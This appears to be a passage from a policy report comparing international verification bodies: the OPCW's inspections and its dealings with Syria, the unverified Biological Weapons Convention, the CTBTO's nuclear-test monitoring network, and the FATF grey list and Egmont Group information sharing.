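Inspectors who take samples at a plant usually analyse them there with a gas chromatograph–mass spectrometer. The machine separates a mixture into its components and breaks each one into fragments, which form a characteristic pattern. Software compares these patterns with a copy of the OPCW Central Analytical Database, which holds reference data on several thousand chemicals relevant to the convention. Laboratories in member states supply the data, specialists validate them, and the Executive Council approves them before inspectors may use them.

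The software can run in a "blinded" mode that displays only matches with the database. Inspectors can then establish whether a sample contains a nerve agent without learning the rest of the company's recipe. However, this mode does not show new agents, because the database has no entries for them.

For disputed or especially serious cases, the secretariat splits the sample and sends it to at least two designated laboratories in different countries. To qualify, a laboratory must do well in three successive proficiency tests and keep taking part every year. The organisers hide relevant chemicals in realistic samples and give the laboratory about two weeks to identify them. A laboratory that reports a chemical that is not there fails outright, since a false positive could start an international crisis. The network includes laboratories in the United States, Russia, China and India, so a government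 that dislikes a result cannot easily dismiss it as the work of its rivals.

### The challenge inspection

Routine inspections cover only sites that a state has declared. The convention also lets any member request a challenge inspection at any location in another member's territory, declared or not, and the inspected state has no right to refuse.

The accusing state must identify the site and explain its suspicion. The director-general then gives the other state at least 12 hours' notice before the inspection team arrives. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council's members, or 31 of 41, vote within 12 hours to block the request as frivolous or abusive. Neither state involved may vote.

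The inspected state can still delay inspectors and limit what they see. It can dispute the boundary of the site and keep them outside for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country, although they can monitor vehicles leaving in the meantime. It can also cover equipment and documents unrelated to chemical weapons.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, although the United States has publicly accused Russia, Iran and others of violating the convention. An accuser would have to reveal some of its intelligence, and four and a half days may be long enough to empty a small laboratory. If the inspectors then found nothing, the suspect could claim that the OPCW had cleared it. The accuser might also face a retaliatory request to inspect its own defence laboratories. The threat of inspection may have deterred some violations, but nobody can measure that.

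Members also have gentler options, such as using the Council to demand an explanation within ten days or inviting OPCW experts onto their own territory. Ukraine has invited experts three times, and they confirmed that battlefield samples contained CS, a riot-control gas that the convention bans as a method of warfare. They had no mandate to say who had used it. In March 2026 the director-general told the Council that allegations from Sudan were serious but that the secretariat had "no authority to act on its own initiative".

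### Syria: a false declaration and its consequences

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus led the United States to threaten air strikes. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) recounts that the OPCW had verified the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile by the following year, but President Bashar al-Assad went on using chemical weapons. From 2014 the secretariat recorded 26 unresolved problems with Syria's declaration, some involving large quantities of agents and munitions.

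A joint UN-OPCW team first investigated who was responsible for the attacks. Russia ended the team's work with a Security Council veto in 2017. No state has a veto at the OPCW, where two-thirds of the members voting can decide. In June 2018, its conference voted 82 to 24 to assign the secretariat to identify the perpetrators in Syria. The secretariat's investigators look for "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone was responsible, a lower standard than proof in a criminal trial.

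Their first report, in April 2020, found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks on the village of Latamenah in 2017. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and sites involved, and Syria did not comply. In April 2021 the conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for the Council and hold office, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. No member had received such a penalty before, according to Newsday.

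The suspension embarrassed Assad's government but did not produce a truthful declaration. Truthful disclosure began only after rebels overthrew him in December 2024. The new authorities let inspectors visit undeclared sites and gave them 34 boxes of documents containing more than 50,000 pages. They also helped with a fifth attribution report, published in January 2026, on a helicopter attack that injured 35 people in 2016.

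Even a cooperative government can lose evidence. In January 2026 an OPCW team went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders that might have been chemical weapons. The secretariat had asked Syria to leave them in place, but Syrian officials reported that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a scrapyard had apparently destroyed them. Inspectors found only parts that might have come from the cylinders, and Syria opened an investigation.

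In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of chemical bombs and rockets. Syria amended its declaration on 15 June, and the Executive Council restored the country's rights on 9 July. *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) reports that the decision had 66 co-sponsors.

SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, points out that the 2021 decision set a stricter condition, under which the director-general first had to confirm that Syria had completed every measure the Council had demanded. At the end of June, 19 of the 26 problems were still open. The Council justified its decision to restore Syria's rights by citing "a significant change in circumstances", L'Orient Today reports. This was a reasonable way to treat a government that had inherited the weapons and was helping to find them, but it means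 the only state ever to receive this penalty regained its rights without meeting the original terms.

### A quarter of the budget missing

Members must pay their assessed contributions to the OPCW within 30 days of the bill. In 2025, late payments forced the secretariat to take €3 million from its cash reserve. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that by November 2026 it was short a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because of unpaid US contributions. The new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that the largest contributor had not paid in full for the year.

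Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency, puts the OPCW's shortfall at about €20 million. The United States owes 22% under the UN scale, or about €18 million, so even if it has paid nothing this year, that would not explain the whole shortfall. A member that misses one year's payment also keeps its vote.

Dallafior ordered every branch of the secretariat to prepare to pause operations from 1 December, while she reviewed the plans for 2027. Deutsch reports that the destruction of weapons in Syria might stop. Syria has told other members that it lacks the money and expertise to do this work alone, and there are more than 100 suspected locations to examine.

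A pause would also affect industry inspections. In 2025 inspectors carried out 46 of their 200 visits after early October, so a pause in December could leave the 2026 plan of 210 visits incomplete. The plan for 2027 is 241 visits. Donations cannot easily fill the gap, because donors tie them to particular purposes. For example, a fund for protecting Ukraine against chemical attack still had €4.8 million unspent in March.

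### The Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans an entire class of weapons but has almost none of the OPCW's administrative machinery. Its only permanent staff work in a support unit in Geneva, which has grown from three people to four and serves nearly 190 member states.

In 1986 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange yearly reports on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. They later added biodefence programmes and vaccine plants. The commitment is political rather than legal, and in recent years only a little over half of the members have sent a report. The convention's staff in Geneva circulate the reports but have no mandate to check them.

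Other governments had a warning about Soviet germ weapons a decade before defectors exposed the Biopreparat programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The Biological Weapons Convention gave the United States no right to send inspectors. It could only complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992.

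Negotiators began work in 1995 on a protocol that would have added compulsory declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations on request. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001.

The American objection that the protocol would not catch cheats was stronger than the objection that it would expose commercial secrets. A small laboratory can grow a dangerous stock from a few cells and destroy it within hours, so weight thresholds like those for chemicals would mean little. The OPCW had by then been inspecting private companies for four years under its confidentiality rules, so protecting commercial secrets was a familiar problem, though drug companies may have had more to lose than makers of flame retardants.

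In December 2022 the members set up a working group to consider verification again. It had not reached an agreement by its preferred deadline, the end of 2025, but it can continue until the review conference due by 2027. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. He did not explain what the system would measure.

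## The nuclear test monitoring network and its data centre

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions of any size, opened for signature in September 1996 and is still not in force. A staff of 325 in Vienna nevertheless already runs a worldwide network that detects nuclear tests. They formally work for a preparatory commission, which most people call the CTBTO, the name of the organisation that will replace it if the treaty takes effect. The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, is in force but has no body to check compliance.

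### The 44-state rule

Many treaties take effect after a fixed number of ratifications, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, which needed 65 from any countries. The test ban treaty names 44 states and cannot take effect until all of them have ratified. The CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) explains that these states were chosen because they took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors, according to IAEA lists. Negotiators wanted to bind every country that might be able to build a bomb, but the rule also lets any one of those countries prevent the treaty from taking effect.

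Nine of the 44 required ratifications are still missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. Support elsewhere is close to universal. In total, 188 states have signed, and Tonga's ratification in 2026 brought the number of ratifications to 179. In April 2026, CTBTO head Robert Floyd told reporters that he saw no realistic prospect of any holdout ratifying alone, according to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw.

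The treaty also requires its monitoring system to be ready on the day it takes effect, so in November 1996 the signatories set up the commission to build the system beforehand. Its staff started work the following March. Every signatory belongs to the commission and owes assessed contributions, even if it has not ratified the treaty. The staff had a head start because an international group of seismologists had been planning a shared network since 1976 and had begun a worldwide trial in 1995 with a prototype data centre near Washington.

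### What the stations measure

The full network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists how many met its technical standards at the end of that year:

| Type | What it measures | Planned | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Ground vibrations, sent continuously | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic | Ground vibrations, sent on request | 120 | 110 |
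| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Sound in the air too low for people to hear | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and, at 40 stations, gases | 80 | 73 |
| Laboratories | Air samples that need a closer look | 16 | 14 |
| **Total** | | **337** | **307 (91%)** |

The first four types show when and where something exploded and roughly how powerful it was, but they cannot show that the explosion was nuclear. Radionuclide stations look for that evidence by drawing air through filters, typically for a day at a time, and measuring the radioactivity of what they collect. Xenon gas is especially useful after underground tests. It hardly reacts with rock, so it can seep out through cracks while radioactive particles stay trapped.

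### From the sensors to national capitals

The stations send their data by satellite and other links to the International Data Centre in Vienna. Software there compares when a signal reached different stations to work out where it came from. It produces a first automatic list of events, then fuller ones as more data arrive. Analysts remove false events, correct locations and issue a reviewed bulletin some days later. In 2025 a committee of experts from member states approved the output of NET-VISA, a machine-learning program, as the analysts' new starting point. The program uses Bayesian statistics to find the set of events that best explains the signals from the whole network.

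Member states can obtain the raw data as well as the lists. In mid-2025, about 2,000 authorised users in 153 states had access, while the other 34 signatories at the time had not yet taken it up. Scientists outside government need a contract for access, and only 28 were active at the end of 2025.

Each government, not the secretariat, decides whether a state has tested a nuclear weapon. The secretariat may go as far as identifying an explosion, as it did after North Korea's test in January 2016. The IAEA, by contrast, keeps states' data secret and announces a finding. The CTBTO's method makes it harder to accuse the secretariat of bias, since any member with competent seismologists can repeat the analysis. Members without such experts depend on others, so the CTBTO has helped 17 states set up or revive national data centres since 2022.

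### The six North Korean tests

North Korea hosts no monitoring stations, but the network recorded all six of its nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. The fourth test took place at 01:30 UTC on 6 January 2016, and CTBTO's *2016 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2016) puts the first automatic detection at 01:36, from 27 primary seismic stations. Those six minutes include the several minutes that seismic waves need to reach distant stations.

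North Korea's largest nuclear test was on 3 September 2017. The first estimate, from 36 stations, was magnitude 5.8. CTBTO (2017) reported that members received the first automatic analysis after about an hour and refined versions within four and six hours, and that further analysis raised the magnitude to 6.1. The *Preface to the Focus Section on North Korea's September 2017 Nuclear Test* gives the US Geological Survey's estimate as 6.3. Because magnitude is logarithmic, a difference of 0.2 can change the estimated explosive yield by more than half. *North Korea Nuclear Tests*, on the seismology website core-man, lists a published estimate equivalent to 109,000 tonnes of TNT, plus or minus 49,000.

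The network has located North Korea's nuclear tests more precisely over time. The probable area of the test shrank from 880 square kilometres in 2006 to 109 in 2017. By the CTBTO's count, 22 stations detected the 2006 test, 61 the 2009 test and 96 the 2013 test, partly because the explosions were larger and partly because more stations were working.

The shape of the waves also helps to separate explosions from other events. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, a collapse pulls it inwards, and in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other. Han, Wu and colleagues (2017), seismologists in China, used these differences to classify three events at the North Korean site in September 2017. The first was mainly an explosion, a smaller one the same day was mainly a collapse, and the third, on 23 September, was mostly sliding, as in an earthquake.

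Radioactive evidence of North Korea's nuclear tests came late or not at all. In 2006 a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada, more than 7,000 km away, picked up xenon consistent with that year's test. In 2009 the network found none. After the test of 12 February 2013, stations at Takasaki in Japan and Ussuriysk in Russia detected xenon, which confirmed nuclear fission, according to CTBTO's *DPRK Nuclear Tests*. No other organisation detected radioactivity from that test. But the xenon arrived about 55 days after the explosion, a month after the UN Security Council had tightened its sanctions. North Korea had announced the test, so few governments were waiting for proof.

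Xenon would matter much more if a state denied a small test. A government could conceivably have set off 500 tonnes of conventional explosives, but nobody would believe it had set off 109,000 tonnes.

The same analysis can clear a country of suspicion. Social media users claimed two tremors in northern Iran in late 2024 were secret nuclear tests, but Floyd said his staff had found them entirely consistent with earthquakes.

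### What cannot happen before the treaty is in force

Floyd told reporters that the network would detect any explosion equivalent to at least 500 tonnes of TNT, about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb, but that he was "way less confident" about smaller ones. North Korea's first test was equivalent to about 500 tonnes. A state might also muffle a test by conducting it in a large underground cavern.

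The main current dispute is about tests in this range. In October 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of secret low-yield tests and told the US military to start nuclear tests of its own. Both countries deny the accusation, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026). The network cannot settle the dispute, because a small enough explosion may leave no signal it can detect.

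The treaty provides for on-site inspections in doubtful cases, but no state can request one until the treaty is in force. Inspectors could then search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres for aftershocks, disturbed ground and radioactive gas. At least 30 of the 51 members of a future Executive Council would have to approve each inspection. This requirement is much stricter than the OPCW's, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless council members vote to stop it. A request to inspect a major power might well fail to get 30 votes.

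The CTBTO nevertheless employs 33 people to prepare for inspections and keeps a roster of about 240 trained experts. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries were rehearsing an inspection in Namibia, the first full exercise since 2014. Floyd explained in Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026) that some played the inspectors and others the inspected state. Russian experts took part, three years after their government withdrew its ratification.

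Two milder procedures are also unavailable: a formal process for states to question each other about suspicious events, and confidence-building measures such as notifying others of large mining blasts. The treaty's governing bodies do not exist yet, so nobody can find a state in breach. The Security Council could punish North Korea only because it has its own powers under the UN Charter.

### Frozen budgets and ageing stations

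The CTBTO puts its 2026 budget at $139.3 million, counting one euro as one dollar. At mid-2025 exchange rates, it is closer to $149 million, about three-quarters of what the IAEA allocates to safeguards. Members froze the budget at its 2025 level, with no allowance for inflation.

Member states have also become slower to pay. By the end of 2024 the CTBTO had collected about 95% of the dollar contributions due for that year, but by the end of 2025 it had collected 84% of that year's. By 9 August 2026, 95 states had paid that year's bill in full and 27 had paid part of it, including China and Russia, according to the CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026). The United States, the largest contributor, was on neither list. The Washington Times (2007) reported that the United States lost its vote in the commission in 2007 over $38 million in unpaid contributions.

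The freeze comes as many stations need new equipment. In 2025 the CTBTO worked on 62 replacement projects and was preparing to repair an undersea cable at Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean. The EU diplomatic service's *EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-ninth session* (EEAS, 2026) warns of growing "technical debt" and its effect on the network's performance. Members have provided some relief by giving up $9.9 million of an earlier surplus to pay for upkeep.

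Auxiliary seismic stations are a particular weakness because the treaty makes the host country pay for running and maintaining them, which several developing countries have struggled to do. Voluntary contributions from the EU, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan help cover these costs, and two Indonesian stations came back into operation in 2025.

### Tsunami warnings and political support

The network also records undersea earthquakes, so the CTBTO supplies data to tsunami warning centres. In 2025, Cuba and Peru became the 21st and 22nd states to sign agreements for this. Researchers have used the data to study whale migration and monsoon rains.

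These uses give countries with no interest in nuclear weapons a reason to host stations and pay their contributions. Diplomats use this argument. Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* reports that Germany called the network a "smoke detector" and praised its early warnings of earthquakes, eruptions and tsunamis. Germany added that countries outside the treaty also benefit, which somewhat weakens the case for joining. India has still not signed, although the 2004 tsunami devastated its coast. Civil uses probably help keep existing members committed, but there is little sign that they win over governments with strategic reasons to stay out.

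### Detection without the tested state's consent

The CTBTO detected North Korea's nuclear tests without North Korea's help, because a large explosion sends seismic waves thousands of kilometres and no government can stop them at its border. Few regulated activities are so easy to detect from a distance. A small nerve-agent laboratory, for example, may give off nothing that a remote sensor could pick up. Whether AI development can be detected remotely is a separate question.

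The network still needs the consent of the 89 countries that host its stations. Only 42 of them have agreements in force that give the CTBTO legal privileges such as duty-free import of equipment. Until the treaty takes effect, sending data is voluntary. In August 2019 an explosion at a Russian missile test site killed at least five people and released radiation. Within days, several Russian radionuclide stations stopped transmitting. Russia said it was not obliged to supply the data.

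From 1997 to 2025 the CTBTO's budgets totalled about $3.1 billion. Installing and upgrading stations accounted for about 18% of this. Most of the rest went on operating the network, analysing its data, preparing for inspections and running the organisation. A government copying this model would therefore have to plan for decades of running costs, even if the treaty never came into force.

Building the system first has probably also made ratification less urgent. Six of the nine holdouts are signatories, so they can already use the data without accepting inspections. But the early start also gave those governments a working system they have reasons to keep. Russia still hosts stations and takes part in the commission despite withdrawing its ratification. In April 2026 the United States was close to finishing its part of the network with an infrasound station in Antarctica, although by August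 it had paid nothing towards that year's budget.

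## Financial crime: the FATF's country lists and the Egmont Group's secure network

The G7 governments created the Paris-based Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. It later began to target the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction as well. It has no inspectors, and states have no legal duty to obey it because it is not based on a treaty. Its members are 38 countries and territories, the European Commission and the Gulf Co-operation Council. More than 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards, most of them through nine regional bodies that work the same way.

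The Egmont Group has no treaty either. Thirteen financial intelligence units founded it in Brussels in 1995. These units are the national offices to which banks report suspicious transactions. FATF standards require every country to have one, and evaluators check how well it works with units abroad.

### How states evaluate one another

Under the FATF's 40 recommendations, countries must, among other things, make money laundering a crime, require banks to identify their customers, and be able to find out who really owns a company. Experts from other governments check whether countries comply in a "mutual evaluation".

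The country first submits its laws and answers a questionnaire. The assessors, usually specialists in law, financial supervision and policing, then visit for about two weeks and interview officials, bankers and others. They draft a report, the country contests the parts it disagrees with, and the plenary, a meeting of all FATF members, adopts a final version. The FATF publishes these reports, whereas the IAEA and the OPCW keep most state filings confidential. A bank in Singapore can therefore read an assessment of how well the Kenyan police investigate money laundering.

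Under FATF (2024) procedures, assessors judge technical compliance separately from effectiveness. For technical compliance, they check whether a country has the right laws and institutions, and rate it on each of the 40 recommendations from "compliant" to "non-compliant". For effectiveness, they check whether the system works, and rate it on 11 outcomes, such as confiscating criminal assets, from "high" to "low". A country with a model confiscation law can still score badly on effectiveness if its courts never use the law.

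The plenary normally discusses two or three evaluation reports at each meeting, and the FATF aims to evaluate each country at least once every 11 years. The current round, which began in 2024, should take six years.

### From a bad report to the grey list

Most of the countries on the FATF's lists in 2026 got there under the rules of the previous round. Those rules sent a country to a special review group if its report met any one of four conditions:

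- It was non-compliant or only partially compliant on at least 20 of the 40 recommendations.
- It had those ratings on at least three of six core recommendations, which cover the crimes of money laundering and terrorist financing, freezing terrorists' assets, customer checks, record-keeping and reporting suspicions.
- Its effectiveness was low or moderate on at least nine of the 11 outcomes, and low on at least two of these.
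- Its effectiveness was low on at least six outcomes.

The country then had a year to improve. If the plenary was still dissatisfied, the government made a formal political commitment to an action plan with deadlines, and the FATF put the country on its list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", usually called the grey list.

A listed country reports its progress up to three times a year. Once the FATF considers the plan substantially complete, it sends a team to confirm that the reforms are real and likely to last. The plenary can then remove the country from the list.

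The black list is for countries with more serious failings. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) names Iran, North Korea and Burma as the three countries on it in October 2026. The FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, such as restricting financial dealings with them. It asks only for enhanced due diligence on Burma, meaning banks should look more closely at customers and payments connected with the country.

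### Monaco's 28 months on the list

MONEYVAL, the FATF's regional partner for much of Europe, adopted a critical report on Monaco in December 2022. Monaco did not improve enough in the year it was given, and the FATF grey-listed it in June 2024.

The action plan required Monaco to ask other countries more often to seize criminal assets, finish staffing its financial intelligence unit, give judges and prosecutors more resources, and impose tougher penalties. In June 2026, the FATF decided that Monaco had substantially completed the plan. *Monaco reports major progress in anti-money laundering fight, FATF plans on-site visit* (Brodie, 2026) reported in September that one step remained before a decision. The FATF removed Monaco from the list on 30 October 2026.

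Other countries' experiences vary widely. The listing dates below come from the June 2026 statement of the FATF (2026).

| Country | Grey-listed | Position after the October 2026 plenary |
|---|---|---|
| Côte d'Ivoire | October 2024 | Removed after 24 months |
| Monaco | June 2024 | Removed after 28 months |
| Bulgaria | October 2023 | Removed after 36 months |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | October 2022 | Removed after 48 months |
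| Cameroon | June 2023 | Still listed; all deadlines missed by June 2026 |
| Haiti | June 2021 | Still listed; all deadlines missed by June 2026 |

Côte d'Ivoire finished sooner than Monaco, so wealth does not explain all of this. But the list works by pressing governments to act, and it is of limited use in Haiti, where the government has had little control over the capital in recent years.

### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

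The FATF asks banks to take a country's grey-listing into account when they assess risk, but not to apply enhanced due diligence because of it. EU law goes further and obliges banks to make extra checks on business involving "high-risk third countries". The European Commission has a mandate to identify these countries itself, as its page *Anti-money laundering and countering the financing of terrorism at international level* explains, but it usually follows the FATF's lists. In June 2025 it added Monaco, which the FATF had grey-listed, so French banks with clients there became legally obliged to make the extra checks.

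Banks in countries without such a law still respond to a listing. Extra checks cost money and a missed case can lead to a large fine, so a bank may charge more, delay payments or drop customers from a listed country. The FATF therefore relies on banks to impose the penalty and cannot control how severe it is.

### From a bank's suspicion to a foreign unit

Suppose a bank in Brussels notices that a small import firm has received €900,000 from a company in Manila and sent it on to Dubai the next day.

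1. The bank files a suspicious transaction report with Belgium's financial intelligence unit. It must not tell the customer.
2. The unit's analysts compare the firm with earlier reports, company registers and any police records they can use.
3. They send a request to the Philippine unit over the Egmont Secure Web, setting out the facts, the suspected crime and what they want the information for.
4. The Philippine unit searches its own records, asks local banks for more if its law allows, and replies.
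5. If the Belgian analysts want to pass the reply to a prosecutor, they must first get the Philippine unit's consent.

The last step reflects the rule that a unit may use what it receives only for the purpose it stated, and needs the sender's permission for any other use. The sender should normally agree promptly, but it can refuse if, for example, disclosure would damage its own investigation. Even with consent, the reply usually serves as a lead and not as evidence. To get bank records that a court will accept, the prosecutor generally has to make a formal request for legal assistance, which can take months.

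This rule slows cases down, but without it many units would send much less. A report may name an informant, an innocent customer or a politician. If a unit could not stop a foreign government from using its files against a dissident, it would have good reason not to share them.

### No central database of transactions

Each financial intelligence unit keeps its own reports of suspicious transactions, and the Secure Web carries only what one unit decides to send another. The Egmont secretariat helps manage shared areas of the network but does not collect the units' files. Neither the FATF nor the Egmont Group holds a central database of the world's suspicious transactions. Tax authorities, by contrast, automatically send each other data on foreign-held bank accounts every year.

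The Egmont Group's *Annual Report 2024–2025* (2026) shows that little of this material crosses borders. In 2024, member units received 22.6 million reports of suspicious or unusual activity. They sent each other 22,625 requests, about one for every thousand reports. They also sent 106,736 "spontaneous disclosures", in which a unit gives useful information to authorities abroad without being asked. These figures give only a rough idea of scale, because they depend on which units answered the group's survey and a single request can cover more than 50 people or companies.

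Keeping the files apart limits the damage from a leak, because a hacker who broke into one unit would not get everyone's records. But an analyst has to guess which country to ask. If a launderer uses banks in five countries, each unit may hold one unremarkable report and never learn of the other four. GCFFC's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), a summit report from a coalition of banks, public authorities and campaigners, says that units receive reports they cannot match across borders.

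The Egmont Group is developing a matching system to improve this. Units in the European Union already have a tool that turns names into coded filters, which let one unit see that another probably has a file on the same person without reading the file. Analysts then know whom to ask, and the unit that holds the file keeps control of its contents.

The US Treasury's financial intelligence unit ran the Secure Web for most of its history, which put one government in the unusual position of operating the system that carried other members' correspondence. In 2023, the Egmont Group launched a replacement that it manages itself. The heads of the member units approve its main policies.

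A unit that cannot protect information may lose access. The Egmont Group suspended Nigeria's unit in July 2017 because it lacked legal independence from the country's anti-corruption police and because members worried about leaks. Nigeria passed a law the following year making the unit autonomous, and the group readmitted it in September 2018. Although the group has no legal powers, the suspension was a strong penalty because Nigerian investigators needed foreign help to trace stolen public money. In July 2025 the heads of the member units made operational independence a core requirement for membership.

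### What grey-listing does to a country's finances

The best-known estimate comes from a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold. They studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and found that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. For a $50 billion economy, that would be $3.8 billion a year.

The difficulty is to separate the effect of the listing from whatever else was going wrong in the country. In simplified form, the paper estimated this equation:

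*Capital inflows (% of GDP) = b × (1 if grey-listed, 0 if not) + control variables + error*

The number *b* is the effect of listing, here about −7.6. Kida and Paetzold chose the controls with lasso, a machine-learning method that starts with a long list of possible variables and discards those that add little to a prediction. They aimed to keep the variables that help predict either capital inflows or listing, because leaving out one that affects both would distort the result.

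Lasso can select only from measured variables. A corruption scandal or a weakening government might both scare off investors and lead to a listing, and the model would then attribute the whole fall in investment to the listing. Separate estimates for direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans are 3.0%, 2.9% and 3.6% of GDP. These add up to 9.5%, compared with the overall estimate of 7.6%, because each figure is approximate. The paper also cannot show how much of the lost money was illicit. If some of it was, that part of the decline was an intended effect of listing.

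A study by Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki (2016) points to a smaller effect. It used data from SWIFT, the network that banks use to send payment instructions, and found that grey-listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, with no change in the number they sent. The two results do not contradict each other, because payments and capital inflows are different things. Together they make it likely that listing hurts countries, but not that every listed country loses capital inflows worth 7.6% of GDP.

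### Whether governments respond

Governments fear being put on the list. The FATF listed Pakistan in June 2018, partly over the financing of militant groups. In February 2020, days before a FATF meeting on Pakistan's progress, a Pakistani court convicted Hafiz Saeed, the founder of Lashkar-e-Taiba, of terrorist financing. India and the United States had wanted him in prison for more than a decade. Pakistan completed the 34 actions the FATF required and left the list in October 2022.

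In a 2019 article, the political scientist Julia Morse found that countries the FATF had listed adopted the laws it wanted against terrorist financing faster than comparable unlisted countries did. She attributed this largely to market pressure. Her evidence is strongest on laws, which are easier to change than police work or the courts.

Consistent with this, the FATF reports that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and institutions in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. NGM's *About the FATF*, a summary of the body's latest annual report, adds that five countries left the grey list in 2024–25, while 11 listed countries had notably improved investigations and prosecutions, and 15 had improved supervision and compliance by private firms. These are the FATF's judgements of its own programme, and they measure activity. A country can investigate more cases without reducing money laundering.

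### How much criminal money the system stops

Studies of how much criminal money authorities recover are much less encouraging. The UN drugs and crime office estimated in 2011 that authorities worldwide seized less than 1% of criminal proceeds, probably around 0.2%. Europol, the EU's police agency, found that member states confiscated about 1.1% of criminal profits between 2010 and 2014. Ronald Pol, a New Zealand researcher, argued in 2020 that the worldwide effort against money laundering deprived criminals of only about 0.1% of their income and cost businesses more than a hundred times what governments recovered. The Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime, whose members include banks and public authorities, also concedes that compliance costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year while recorded confiscations remain small.

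All these percentages depend on a guess at how much criminals earn. Even if the true total were a fifth of the estimate, governments would still be recovering at most a few percent of it.

Defenders of the system reply that confiscation is the wrong measure of its success. Customer checks may stop some criminals from opening accounts, and a bank report can help to convict a trafficker whose money is long gone. Both points are reasonable, but GCFFC acknowledges that nobody measures the preventive effect, so defenders cannot show that the benefits justify the costs.

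Banks report many payments, partly because regulators fine them for missing suspicious ones but rarely for reporting harmless ones. Europol found in 2017 that only about a tenth of reports in the EU led to further investigation.

### Charities and poor countries

The same fears lead banks to drop customers who bring in little profit and some risk, a practice known as de-risking. In 2013 Barclays, a British bank, moved to close the accounts of firms that Somalis in Britain used to send money home. Somalia had almost no working banks, and many families lived on these transfers. In a 2017 survey by the Charity & Security Network, an American campaign group, two-thirds of US charities working abroad also reported problems with banks, such as delayed transfers and demands for extra paperwork.

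Governments have also used FATF standards as cover for repression. Until 2016, the recommendation on charities described them as particularly vulnerable to terrorist abuse. In December 2020, Türkiye passed a law that let the interior ministry suspend the officers of charities under investigation for terrorism, and presented it as compliance with the standards. Amnesty International called this a pretext for silencing critics. In October 2021, ten months after the law passed, the FATF grey-listed Türkiye and urged it to concentrate on charities at real risk.

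Poorer countries object to the list's composition. None of the 22 countries and territories on it in June 2026 was an FATF member in its own right, and seven were on the UN's list of least developed countries. The FATF's members, who decide on listings, include most of the world's big financial centres, through which much of the illicit money passes. The United States got the lowest possible effectiveness rating for company ownership in 2016, but its other scores kept it clear of the thresholds.

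Members are not immune, however. Türkiye spent nearly three years on the grey list, and the FATF (2025) removed South Africa after 32 months.

The FATF has accepted much of the criticism and changed its rules:

- In November 2023 it revised the recommendation on charities so that governments should apply only targeted measures, in proportion to the risk, and should not disrupt legitimate work.
- In October 2024 it decided to concentrate its reviews on its own members, high-income countries and countries with more than $10 billion in financial assets. It will normally leave out the least developed countries unless they pose a significant risk, and will give any that it does review two years to improve before listing. It expected this to halve the number of poorer countries on the list.
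- In February 2025 it changed its first recommendation to encourage simpler checks on low-risk customers.
- In June 2026 the FATF (2026) amended its sixth recommendation so that sanctions do not block humanitarian aid.

In the new round of evaluations, the FATF (2022) gives countries three years to correct the main faults. Measures against countries that fail to do so then start automatically.

These reforms address what the FATF asks of governments, but they do less to change banks' incentives. A bank will still lose money on a small Somali transfer firm if the checks cost more than the fees. Banks have continued to cut off whole classes of customers, even though the FATF has said for years, in each grey-list statement, that its standards do not call for this.

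### Small budgets and large costs elsewhere

The FATF's *Annual Report 2023-2024* (2025) puts its 2024 budget at €14.3 million, about a thirtieth of the IAEA's regular budget. The FATF had 68 staff, eight of them on loan from governments. AML Intelligence's *FATF grows its budget by €1M to €12.9M last year* (2023) counted 71, so staff numbers have not grown with the budget since then.

FATF members pay fees based on the size of their economies. Voluntary contributions for particular projects supply 34% of the budget, a high share for a body that evaluates its donors. Ministers agreed in April 2024 to increase core funding.

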